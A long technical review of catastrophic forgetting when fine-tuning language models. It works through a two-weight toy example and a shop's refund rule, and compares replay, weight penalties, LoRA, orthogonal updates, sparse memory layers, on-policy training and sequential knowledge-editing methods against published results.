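Suppose that earlier training set the weights to (1, 1). For an old case with input (1, 1) and target 2, the model correctly outputs 1 + 1 = 2. For a new case with input (1, 0) and target 3, it outputs 1. With half the squared error as the loss, a training step on the new case changes each weight by η × (target − output) × its input. The second input is zero, so only the first weight changes. With a learning rate η of 0.5, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 2.5 and 2.75, and approaches 3. The weights (3, 1) fit the new case, but the model now outputs 4 for the old case instead of 2.

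| Training | Final weights | Old case, target 2 | New case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | (1, 1) | 2 | |
| Input (1, 0), target 3, alone | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| Input (1, 0), target 3, together with the old case | (3, −1) | 2 | 3 |
| Input (1, −1), target 2, alone | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |

Training on both cases gives (3, −1), which fits both. The damage therefore came from leaving the old case out of the loss, not from a lack of capacity.

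The new case in the bottom row does no harm, even though training ignores the old one. A step on a new case changes the old output by

η × (target − output) × (old input · new input)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two inputs and adding the results. For (1, 1) and (1, 0) this gives 1, and for (1, 1) and (1, −1) it gives 1 − 1 = 0. When the product is zero, the inputs are at right angles, and training on one doesn't change the answer to the other. Each weight matrix in a language model also multiplies lists of inputs, but these lists have thousands of numbers, and the product of two of them is usually not zero.

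Keeping the weights close to their old values doesn't guarantee that an update will preserve the old answers. The harmful solution (3, 1) is 2 away from the starting weights, while (3, −1), which preserves the old answer, is 2.8 away.

### Replay

Replay mixes earlier examples into the new training data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. Even a small share of old examples can prevent most of the damage. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tested an adapter that had learned to reason from repeated solutions. After further training on instruction examples, the adapter lost 36.1 percentage points of its earlier performance, but only 3.8 points when 2 of the 32 examples in each batch came from the old training data. The same share was not enough in a harsher test with answer-only examples, where performance still fell by 39.6 points,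 compared with 72.9 without replay.

An owner can replay the examples from its own earlier updates, but rarely has the developer's training data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built from Nemotron 3 Super, whose developer published the data from its later training stages. The training mix combined some of these data with text that the unmodified model generated. Owners of Llama or Qwen models don't have the original data, so they can only use generated text or public data that resemble it.

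Generated text turns out to work well. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, add a replay term to the loss:

L = L_new + λ × L_replay

The number λ sets the strength of the protection. L_replay is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of a frozen copy of the original model and those of the model in training, measured on text that the original model wrote. The researchers taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, from about 200,000 examples. To get replay text, they gave the original model only the marker that opens a document, and it produced passages such as the start of a medical trial report or a few lines of Python. With this text and the KL penalty, the model learned Verilog and kept almost all of its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge.

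Public text from another model's training set worked equally well with the KL penalty. But ordinary next-token training on that text caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this training made the model learn the unfamiliar replay text as well as the Verilog, whereas the KL penalty only requires the model's predictions to stay the same.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that ordinary training on public stand-ins for the pre-training data helped with the new task. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and on Basque questions by 2%. The experiments measured only the new task, so they don't show whether the stand-ins protected older abilities. Replay also lengthens training, by a third if a quarter of the steps go to old material.

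Replay can't prevent forgetting once a model has no spare capacity. In the two-weight model, only the weights (3, −1) fit the first two cases. They give −1 for a third case with the input (0, 1) and the target 5, so no weights fit all three. Marek and colleagues found the same limit in a language model with 6 million weights. After training on 20 tokens per weight, the model could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, but after 17,000 tokens per weight, improving at one made it worse at the other. This could affect owners of small open-weight models, some of which were trained on up to 60,000 tokens per weight. But the 1-billion-weight Llama evidently still had enough spare capacity to learn Verilog.

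The amount of material to replay also grows with every update, which is why Lin and colleagues consider replay a poor long-term solution. A firm may be unable to keep its old examples if contracts or privacy rules require it to delete customer data.

### A penalty on important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the old examples with a record of which weights mattered to them. It adds a penalty to the loss:

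L = L_new + (λ/2) × Σ F_i × (w_i − w_i*)²

Here w_i* is the value of weight i after the old training, and F_i, its Fisher information, measures how strongly the old outputs depend on that weight. To calculate F_i, a program takes the slope of the log-probability of each old answer with respect to the weight, squares it and averages the squares. The larger F_i is, the harder it is for new training to move the weight away from w_i*.

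In the two-weight model, both weights are equally important to the old case, with F = 1. Training on the new case with λ = 1 ends at (2, 1), which gives 3 for the old case and 2 for the new one, so both answers are off by 1. A larger λ keeps the old answer closer to correct but leaves the new one further off. No value of λ leads to (3, −1), because the penalty is calculated separately for each weight and doesn't account for a fall in one offsetting a rise in the other. A full table of how all pairs of weights interact would solve this, but for a model with 8 billion weights the table would have 64 quintillion entries.

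EWC helps, but less than replay. *Sculpting subspaces* (Red Hat, 2025) compared several methods on T5-large, an older language model, which learned 15 text-classification tasks one after another. Average accuracy was 7.4% with plain fine-tuning, 45.1% with EWC and 54.2% with replay.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, developed a method similar to EWC that needs less computation. It treats the weights that moved most during a task as important to that task and penalises later changes to them. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads text and images, on five reasoning tasks in sequence. Its final average accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best ordinary reinforcement-learning method. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered.

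The list of protected weights is empty when the owner's first task begins, so at that point nothing protects what the developer taught the model. Even so, the average score on 11 outside tests rose from 59.5% to 64.3%. Accuracy on one of them, a set of questions about photographs of real scenes, fell from 68.2% to 49.4%.

### Low-rank updates

A LoRA adapter limits an update to a few patterns of change, so it might also limit the damage. In 2024, Dan Biderman and colleagues reported in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning but also learned less. Later results are less favourable. Lin and colleagues taught a model a series of facts and found that its score on other factual questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA. On Red Hat's sequence of 15 tasks, average accuracy after LoRA training was 1.6%, lower than after full fine-tuning.

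Marek and colleagues report that LoRA "learns less and forgets more" than full fine-tuning. But they used the same very low learning rate for every method, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage because it needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning.

An adapter's low rank restricts the kind of change it can make, but the model still uses the adapter for every answer, including answers about subjects that weren't in the adapter's training data. Keeping the adapter separate, so that the owner can switch it off, protects old knowledge more dependably than the low rank does.

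### Protected directions

The harmless case in the two-weight model suggests another remedy, which is to confine updates to directions at right angles to what the model already uses. Red Hat's method looks for these directions in the weights themselves. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple parts:

W = σ1 u1 v1ᵀ + σ2 u2 v2ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction v, produces one output direction u and has a strength σ. The method treats the strongest parts as established knowledge and the weak ones as spare capacity. The share it protects varies between layers. A layer that passes its input on almost unchanged keeps more, and one that transforms its input heavily keeps less. Before each training step, the program calculates the planned update G and subtracts the component that lies within the protected parts:

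G' = G − U Uᵀ G V Vᵀ

U and V hold the protected output and input directions.

This works perfectly in the two-weight model. The weights (1, 1) have a single direction, (1, 1), and protecting it allows changes only along (1, −1). Training on the new case, without the old example, then moves the weights from (1, 1) to (3, −1), which fits both cases.

However, this result depends on the weights happening to point the same way as the old input. If earlier training had ended at (2, 0), which also fits the old case, the method would have protected the direction (1, 0), and the model couldn't have learned the new case at all. In addition, the formula removes only changes that connect a protected input direction to a protected output direction, so an update can still change the model's response to an old input in an unprotected output direction. Red Hat's statement that every update leaves earlier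 knowledge intact is therefore too strong.

On the 15 tasks, the method reached 71.3%, well above replay but only 1.7 points ahead of O-LoRA, which trains a new adapter for each task and pushes it to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the earlier ones. On a shorter sequence of five tasks, the lead was 0.1 points. Sorting news articles and reviews into categories is also very different from learning a firm's documents. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from orthogonal adapters when a model learned facts in sequence, although forgotten facts often left traces in the model's probabilities.

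### Sparse memory layers

Another way to avoid overlap is to store different facts in different weights. A memory layer is a large table of slots that replaces one of the model's ordinary layers, and the model reads only a few slots for each token. Lin and colleagues used a model with 1.3 billion weights and a table of a million slots. For each token, the model runs four parallel lookups and reads 32 slots in each.

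This isn't enough by itself, since some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and training every slot that a new fact touches still causes a lot of forgetting. Lin and colleagues therefore rank the slots with a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words:

score = (slot's share of all reads in this batch) × ln( (N + 1) / (n + 1) )

N is the number of batches in a background sample of general text, and n is the number of those in which the model reads the slot. With 1,000 background batches, a slot that gets 2% of the model's reads for the new fact and is read in 9 background batches scores 0.02 × ln(1001/10), or about 0.09. A slot read in all 1,000 scores zero, however often the model reads it for the new fact. Training then changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

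The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, each in 64 different wordings. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions it had not trained on, fell by 11% with sparse memory, compared with 89% with full fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA. It learned the new facts at least as well with sparse memory as with the other two methods. Part of the difference in forgetting comes from the optimizer, the rule that turns slopes into steps. Each method used the optimizer that suited it best, and the one that suited sparse memory made the other two forget less but also learn less.

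Common open-weight models don't have memory layers, so an owner has to add them. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added them to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. They first trained the new layers on 50,000 general chatbot answers, then trained selected slots on 60,000 medical exam questions. The table below includes perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

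| Method | Medical exam (new) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

Sparse memory did almost no damage, but it learned about half as much as the other methods. It also made the model about 10% larger. The memory had to be added alongside the original layers, because replacing them raised perplexity by about a quarter. Gupta and colleagues tested one very small model and call the study a work in progress.

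### Does forgetting follow the change in outputs?

The remedies so far control which weights change or which examples the loss includes. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked instead at how much the model's answers change. They claim that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the original and updated models' output probabilities on the new task. If that were true, an owner could predict the damage without any old examples.

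The idea came from comparing reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on answers someone else wrote. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science and tool use. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left the older abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them substantially.

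Reinforcement learning can teach the refund rule while changing the model's answers less than supervised fine-tuning does. Suppose the refund period is 14 days, and the model answers a customer with "30 days" 60% of the time, "14 days" 30% and "two weeks" 10%. Reinforcement learning rewards both right answers when the model produces them, and ideally raises them in proportion, to 75% and 25%. Supervised fine-tuning on emails in which staff always wrote "two weeks" raises that answer to 100%. Both models are now always right, but the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the original ones is 0.92 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting with right-or-wrong rewards, reinforcement learning ends at the always-right model closest to the original.

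For a stricter test, they trained a small network to recognise clothes and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. Any even digit counted as a right answer for an even image, so many different sets of probabilities were equally correct. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. One might expect this from the two-weight model, where the harmless solution was the more distant one.

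Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would change the small network's outputs least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that forgetting depends more on the size of the change than on the training method, at least in a small network. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

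Later measurements are less tidy:

- *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting.
- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six data points for each model and task.
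- *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's internal circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular computation, and suggests that this may explain some of what the divergence doesn't.

The two-weight model shows what can go wrong. The weights (3, 1) and (3, −1) give the same output for the new case, so no measurement on the new case can tell them apart, yet one of them ruins the old answer. Luo and colleagues make this objection in general form. They prove a limit on forgetting that uses the divergence on the old task:

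drop in old score ≤ B × √( (H/2) × KL_old )

B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and KL_old is the average divergence per token on old questions. For answers of up to 200 tokens with scores between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.0001 per token guarantees that the score drops by at most 10 percentage points. The divergence on the new task gives a similar guarantee only if the old and new tasks are alike.

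Their experiments also show that reinforcement learning doesn't prevent forgetting. The table gives average accuracy over the five image-and-text tasks, measured right after training on each task and again at the end of the sequence. GRPO and GSPO are common forms of reinforcement learning.

| Method | Right after each task | After all five | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 points |
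| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 points |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 points |

Reinforcement learning roughly halved the damage, which supports the comparison in *RL's Razor* but does not show that on-policy training solves the problem. An owner can use the divergence on new data as a warning sign, but should still test the old abilities directly.

### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers. A shop more often has examples of good answers, such as replies by its best staff. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use such examples for on-policy training. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), is a form of on-policy context distillation in which the teacher's prompt includes a good answer to the question being trained on. The teacher expresses the content of that answer in the model's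 own way, so matching the teacher requires less change than matching the example itself. On a tool-use task, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 for the teacher and 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the examples.

| New task | Method | New task | Average of six older tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Before training | 32.1% | 65.5% |
| Science | Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2% | 53.4% |
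| Science | SDFT | 70.2% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | Before training | 42.9% | 65.5% |
| Tool use | Supervised fine-tuning | 63.2% | 56.0% |
| Tool use | SDFT | 70.6% | 65.4% |

Qwen2.5-7B's score for following instructions fell from 74.3% to 35.3% after supervised fine-tuning on science. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) was better than supervised fine-tuning at teaching the model facts. After SDFT on articles about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of questions about them entirely correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning and 91% for the original model with the right article in its prompt.

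SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long, because the student has to write answers during training. It also needs a model that can make good use of an example. On the science task, SDFT beat supervised fine-tuning by seven points with 14 billion weights and by four points with 7 billion, but did worse with 3 billion. Students sometimes pick up phrases such as "Based on the text...", which make sense only for the teacher, because only the teacher is given a text. A teacher can still pull the student too far from the original model. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the KL rule and derives the extra forgetting that a poorly matched teacher should cause.

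The best teacher here was a slowly moving average of the student's weights. Ye and colleagues preferred a frozen teacher, but here it fell behind as the student improved. A frozen teacher is simpler for a short update, and a slow average may be worth trying for a long one.

### The learning rate

Much of the evidence against supervised fine-tuning is weakened by how the experiments chose training settings. The experiments with SDFT chose each method's settings by its score on the new task alone, which favours aggressive settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated the science and tool-use experiments but chose the settings by the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in nine older abilities.

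On tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches cost supervised fine-tuning about one percentage point on the new task and preserved nine more points of the older abilities. With settings chosen by the sum, the difference from SDFT nearly disappeared on two of three tasks:

| New task | Supervised: gain / older abilities lost | SDFT: gain / older abilities lost |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 / 1.4 points | 37.0 / 3.2 points |
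| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.7 points | 28.5 / 2.1 points |
| US bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 points | 26.7 / 5.4 points |

SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam. With a loss of at most three points in older abilities, SDFT could gain 18.5 points on the exam, while supervised fine-tuning could gain only 7.3. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, but it still caused severe forgetting at high ones.

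This undermines the claim that training has to be on-policy to avoid forgetting, but not the KL rule, since gentler training may change the outputs less. *RL's Razor* compared many settings for each method and still found an advantage for reinforcement learning, so the learning rate probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. The learning rate could also have affected the medical exam comparison by Gupta and colleagues, who used only one for each method.

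Marek and colleagues found that a lower learning rate needs proportionally more steps to reach the same result, and that below a certain point, lowering it further doesn't reduce forgetting. With replay, they could train at a high rate with little forgetting.

Owners can't tell from the training run whether they have chosen good settings. Joshi and colleagues tracked the loss on the new task and the change in the weights, but neither showed which runs had caused severe forgetting. The only reliable check they found was to test the older abilities. Three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests, led to the same settings as testing all nine abilities. A search that starts with small batches and lowers the learning rate whenever scores on the older abilities drop by more than two points needed 4 training runs instead of 21.

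### Options without the developer's data

Most of these remedies work without the developer's training data, although some need a substitute for it.

| Remedy | What the owner needs besides the new data | Usable without the original data? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | A few tests of older abilities | Yes |
| Separate LoRA adapter | Software that attaches it only when needed | Yes |
| Replay | Text generated by the original model, or similar public text | Yes, preferably with a KL penalty |
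| Elastic weight consolidation | Old examples, to estimate which weights matter | For the owner's own earlier tasks; generated text might serve for the rest |
| Protected directions | Only the weights | Yes |
| Sparse memory | General text and an extra training stage to add the layers | Yes, but tested only on a very small retrofitted model |
| SDFT | Good example answers and a model of about 7 billion weights or more | Yes |
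| Reinforcement learning | A reliable way to score answers | Yes |

For the shoe shop, the simplest starting point is a separate adapter, a low learning rate and a short set of old questions to run after each update. If the old answers get worse, the next step would be to have the original model generate general text and add the KL penalty. The shop should also keep its own earlier examples where the law allows, because text from the original model can't contain what the shop added in training last spring.

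## Can facts pile up in the weights over many updates?

An owner who updates a model every week makes 52 updates a year, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. Damage too small to notice after one update can add up over fifty. Most experiments on forgetting stop after one update or a short series of tasks, so an owner needs evidence from longer series.

### Twenty facts, one at a time

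O'Neill and colleagues invented facts for a model to learn, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when its temperature falls below −10 °C. They trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on Qwen3-4B for the first fact, merged it into the weights, and then repeated the process on the updated model with a new adapter for each further fact. After twenty facts, they asked the model about the first nineteen, with no text about them in the prompt.

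The study compared two kinds of training data. With repeated statements, the model trained repeatedly on the same sentence in two fixed formats. With varied examples, it trained on 24 different texts per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a particular situation, and contrasts with the ordinary rule that the fact contradicts.

Strict marking accepted only the answer to the question, while lenient marking also accepted a statement of the relevant fact. One question was whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The reply "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" passes under lenient marking but fails under strict marking because it leaves out the answer, that the vessel would melt. Right after learning a single fact from repeated statements, models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking.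 The gap was 3 to 4 points when they learned from varied examples. Training eight times as long on the repeated sentence did not make the models consistently better at using the fact.

The difference grew as the facts accumulated:

| How the model learned each fact | Strict accuracy on facts 1–19, after fact 20 |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, repeated statements | 1% |
| Distillation, off-policy | 13% |
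| Distillation, on-policy with forward KL | 27% |
| Distillation, on-policy with reverse KL | 31% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, varied examples | 46% |

With a second set of invented facts, retention was 2.9% after training on repeated statements and 36.8% after training on varied examples. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) also supports using richer training data. Its method introduces new facts through stories, and accuracy on earlier facts fell only modestly over five successive batches.

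On-policy distillation kept at least twice as much as distillation on the teacher's fixed answers, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning on varied examples did better than both. Distillation used only the questions from those examples, and the teacher supplied the answers with the fact in its prompt. The teacher for each fact was the model as already updated, so it may have passed on damage from earlier updates. For an owner who has well-written examples, distillation may not preserve more than fine-tuning on them.

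### Later training decides what survives

To find out why varied examples helped, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, and varied the training data for the first fact and the later ten separately. They repeated this with 24 different first facts. The table gives strict accuracy on the first fact after training on all eleven.

| | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
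|---|---|---|
| First fact: repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact: varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the first fact by an average of 37.6 points. Using them for the first fact lowered it by 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error. A shop therefore can't protect an important rule just by teaching that rule well. It also has to use varied examples in every later update, because a few updates without them can make the model lose rules it learned properly months before.

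Varied examples may work partly because they change the weights less. Training for 24 steps on one sentence moved the weights further than training for 24 steps on different texts, presumably because steps on the same sentence all push in the same direction. The experiment didn't hold the size of the change constant, so it can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of a smaller update.

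O-LoRA's penalty on overlap between adapters made little difference. Accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 44.4% without the penalty and 46.7% with it. The penalty had little to remove because the adapters barely overlapped without it. On a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical), their average overlap was 0.0076 without the penalty and 0.0029 with it.

### What the model loses and what it keeps

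In 54 cases, the model had learned a fact from repeated statements but by the end answered every question about it wrongly. O'Neill and colleagues measured the log-probability of a sentence stating each of these facts and found that a median of 69% of the increase from the original training remained. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. A shop's AI assistant with this problem might answer a question about delivery charges with the refund period it learned last week.

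This is only indirect evidence that the facts survived, because it rests on one sentence per fact, and O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that the right answers could be recovered.

Even the best training data did broad damage. After the model was taught twenty facts with varied examples, its accuracy on 100 general questions, mostly about mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. A test this small can be off by several points, but that is still a large loss for twenty facts. The updated model could still use text in its prompt fairly well. When O'Neill and colleagues put the relevant fact back in the prompt, it correctly answered 77.4% of the questions that required applying or combining facts, compared with about 46% from its weights alone.

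These results probably understate how well weight updates can work. Most of the facts contradict what the model already knew, whereas much of what a firm teaches a model is new to it. The retention figures also come from a model with only 4 billion weights, and gentler training settings might have caused less forgetting.

None of the conditions used replay either, though all twenty facts came to only 480 varied examples, which an owner could easily keep. An owner could also restart from the untouched base model after each new fact and train on all the facts so far. For twenty facts, this means processing 24 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 5,040 examples instead of 480. For a thousand, it means about 12 million instead of 24,000, so an owner would have to collect new facts and retrain once per batch.

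### Editing weights with a formula

Knowledge editing tries to avoid general training altogether. It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "shop, refund period, 14 days", and changes only a few matrices in the middle of the model. Each of these matrices turns a list of numbers k, the key, into another list v, the value. Here the key represents the subject. The program first searches for a value that would make the model answer "14 days", and then calculates new weights W that produce this value from the key. MEMIT, a widely used editor from 2022, chooses the weights that minimise

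λ₁ × Σ ‖W kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ₂ × Σ ‖W k₀ − W₀ k₀‖²

The first sum covers the new facts. The second covers keys k₀ from general text, for which the edited matrix should give the same values as the original W₀. In the two-weight model, this formula gives the harmless solution (3, −1) directly, because the old case is in the second sum.

The formula works well for thousands of facts at once but breaks down when they arrive one after another. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, traced part of the problem to growing weights. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, the overall magnitude of the matrices edited with MEMIT had grown more than tenfold. The five edited layers then supplied about 85% of the total magnitude of the signals that the model adds together to produce its answer, overwhelming the signals from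 the other layers.

The editors also made the model assign too high a probability to the new facts. An unedited Llama 3 8B gave facts it had already learned an average probability of 49%, while edited facts got between 75% and 99%, depending on the method. Gupta and colleagues' editor, ENCORE, stops searching for a value as soon as the new answer becomes the most probable, and it penalizes distance from the original weights. After 10,000 edits with ENCORE, the model showed no noticeable loss on six general language tests.

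Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found an update that gives the same result as solving for all the facts together. In simplified form, it is

W_new = W + λ₁ × (v − W k) kᵀ A⁻¹

The part in brackets is the current error on the new fact. The matrix A is a running total built from the keys of the general text and of every fact so far, including the new one. Multiplying by its inverse keeps the update small in directions that earlier keys use heavily. The owner has to store only A, not the old examples. Liu and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the weights then stay within a fixed limit however many facts arrive. With MEMIT's usual method, the limit rises in proportion to the number of edits. The updates match joint editing exactly only when the edited layers don't affect each other's keys and values.

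After 10,000 single edits, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer to 91.3% of the original prompts but only 49.0% of reworded ones. On a second benchmark, ZsRE, the figures were 90.9% and 84.5%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 70.5% after the full set of edits from either benchmark, down from 72.5% and 73.5% respectively after the first thousand.

StableEdit, introduced in *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has gone much further. It keeps a running average of the gradients from the edits, along with their spread, and uses both to rescale each new edit. These estimates become more accurate as edits accumulate, so early edits help later ones. After 20,000 edits, a Mistral model answered 78.9% of the edited questions correctly with the rescaling and 39.1% without it, which was also its score before editing.

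In tests by Ma and colleagues, three models answered 71% to 75% of the edited questions correctly after 500,000 edits in batches of 100, and 65% to 68% of reworded ones. On Llama 3 8B, each edit took a tenth of a second. The researchers tested the models' general abilities only up to 30,000 edits, and those abilities held up well.

### Lenient marking

These scores overstate how useful the edited models would be. ENCORE's 89% success rate on Llama 3 8B means that the new answer was more probable than the old one in 89% of cases. If the model gives the new answer, "14", a probability of 3% and the old answer, "30", a probability of 2%, the edit counts as a success, although the model will almost always say something else. Ordinary MEMIT scored about 50% on the same test, which is roughly chance.

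*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) identifies two further problems in the standard tests. Many of them give the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer while it predicts the next one, so an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions. They also cut the model's answer off at the length of the correct one. If the correct answer is "14 days", an assistant that says "14 days, or 30 days if you prefer" would get full marks.

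Yang and colleagues tested six editors by letting the edited model write complete answers and having another model judge them. The average success rate was 38.5% after a single edit, compared with about 96% in earlier reports, and fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits in sequence. Ma and colleagues acknowledge Yang and colleagues' criticism. Their own 500,000-edit result uses token matching, so it can't be compared directly with O'Neill and colleagues' 46% after twenty facts.

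*EtCon* (2025) used the more realistic kind of test. Its method adds facts to the weights with a restricted form of fine-tuning, then uses reinforcement learning to train the model to apply them in its own answers. Its average scores were between 44% and 57% across three benchmarks and two models, always at least eight points ahead of the next best method. The method remained stable over 3,000 edits.

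When an editing method fails, it tends to damage older facts most. *HiEdit* (2026) shows sample answers after up to 20,000 edits. Other methods often gave garbled or wrong answers, especially for early edits. The paper's own method, which edits different layers for different facts, kept both old and recent facts in these samples. Other abilities can decline after far fewer edits. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), an edited Llama 3.1 8B's score on an instruction-following test fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

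### Half a million real changes

Many editing tests use made-up facts. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) instead collected changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, has 506,035 question-and-answer pairs in eight batches, including new facts and corrections to old ones.

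In tests on five models with 7 to 8 billion weights each, MEMIT and similar editors collapsed within a few hundred edits. WISE, an editor that stores its changes in a separate copy of some weights, avoided collapse but had lost its benefit by about 10,000 edits.

Plain LoRA did better than these specialised editors. It absorbed roughly the first 100,000 facts well, but then its performance declined until the model was no better than before the updates, and on some tests worse. A variant merged the new adapter with the previous one after training on each batch, giving one of the two a weight of 0.25. It learned less at first but overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 facts. Training on new batches sometimes improved answers about earlier ones.

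Retrieval beat every form of weight update. It was almost perfect on the original questions and answered 78.6% of reworded ones, but it took up to twice as long to answer. It also got worse at reworded questions about older batches as the store filled up. It helped little with questions that combined two facts, because it found both only 10% of the time.

The number of facts a model has learned can be a misleading measure of how many updates it has gone through without failing. LoRA learned the half-million facts in only eight rounds of training, and plain LoRA began to fail after about three.

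| Method | Facts | Separate updates | Result at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA with varied examples | 20 | 20 | 46% of questions about earlier facts, strictly marked |
| EtCon | 3,000 | 3,000 | Stable under realistic testing |
| ENCORE | 10,000 | 100 | New answer more probable than the old one for 89% |
| Liu and colleagues' editor | 10,000 | 10,000 | 91% of original prompts, 49% of reworded ones |
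| LoRA with merging | 506,035 | 8 | Stable, but well below retrieval |
| StableEdit | 500,000 | 5,000 | 71–75% by token matching |

The 3,000 edits in *EtCon* are the most relevant of these results for an assistant that writes its own answers, but the average score there was only about half. The StableEdit results suggest that the weights can take far more edits without collapsing, but they don't show that a customer would get a correct and complete reply.

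### When a new fact replaces an old one

The old answer may still be in the weights after a successful edit. O'Neill and colleagues cite work in which masking fewer than 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of edits made with MEMIT and a related method. After its update, the shop should therefore test for the old answer, "30 days", as well as the new one, "14 days".

Formula-based editing has a particular problem with corrections. Suppose the shop taught the model "30 days" last spring with Liu and colleagues' method, and now teaches it "14 days" for the same key. The calculation includes both as facts to preserve. If they had equal weight and nothing else affected the fit, the best fit would be the midpoint between their values, which need not correspond to either answer. If the shop has kept the old fact's key and value, it can avoid this by subtracting their contribution from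 the running totals before adding the new fact's.

The refund rule also depends on the order date, which "shop, refund period, 14 days" doesn't include. The shop would need separate facts for orders placed before and after the change, or varied examples that show the model which refund period applies to an order.

### Memories that fade

Some facts expire without a correction. A customer who is travelling this week will be home next month, but probably won't tell the assistant. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, built a LoRA adapter in which each memory has its own lifespan. They used a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model and treated the 32 columns of the adapter's B matrix as storage. Each kind of fact goes into two of the columns, which gives 496 possible pairs. Between events, every column shrinks:

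column after t days = column × e^(−t/τ)

A small controller network decides whether to store a fact, how many training steps to use, and which of five values of τ to assign. After 60 days, the column keeps 9% of its strength if τ is 25 days, 86% if τ is 400 days, and almost all of it if τ is 20,000 days, the highest setting. A second adapter learns to answer "Unknown" when a memory has become too weak.

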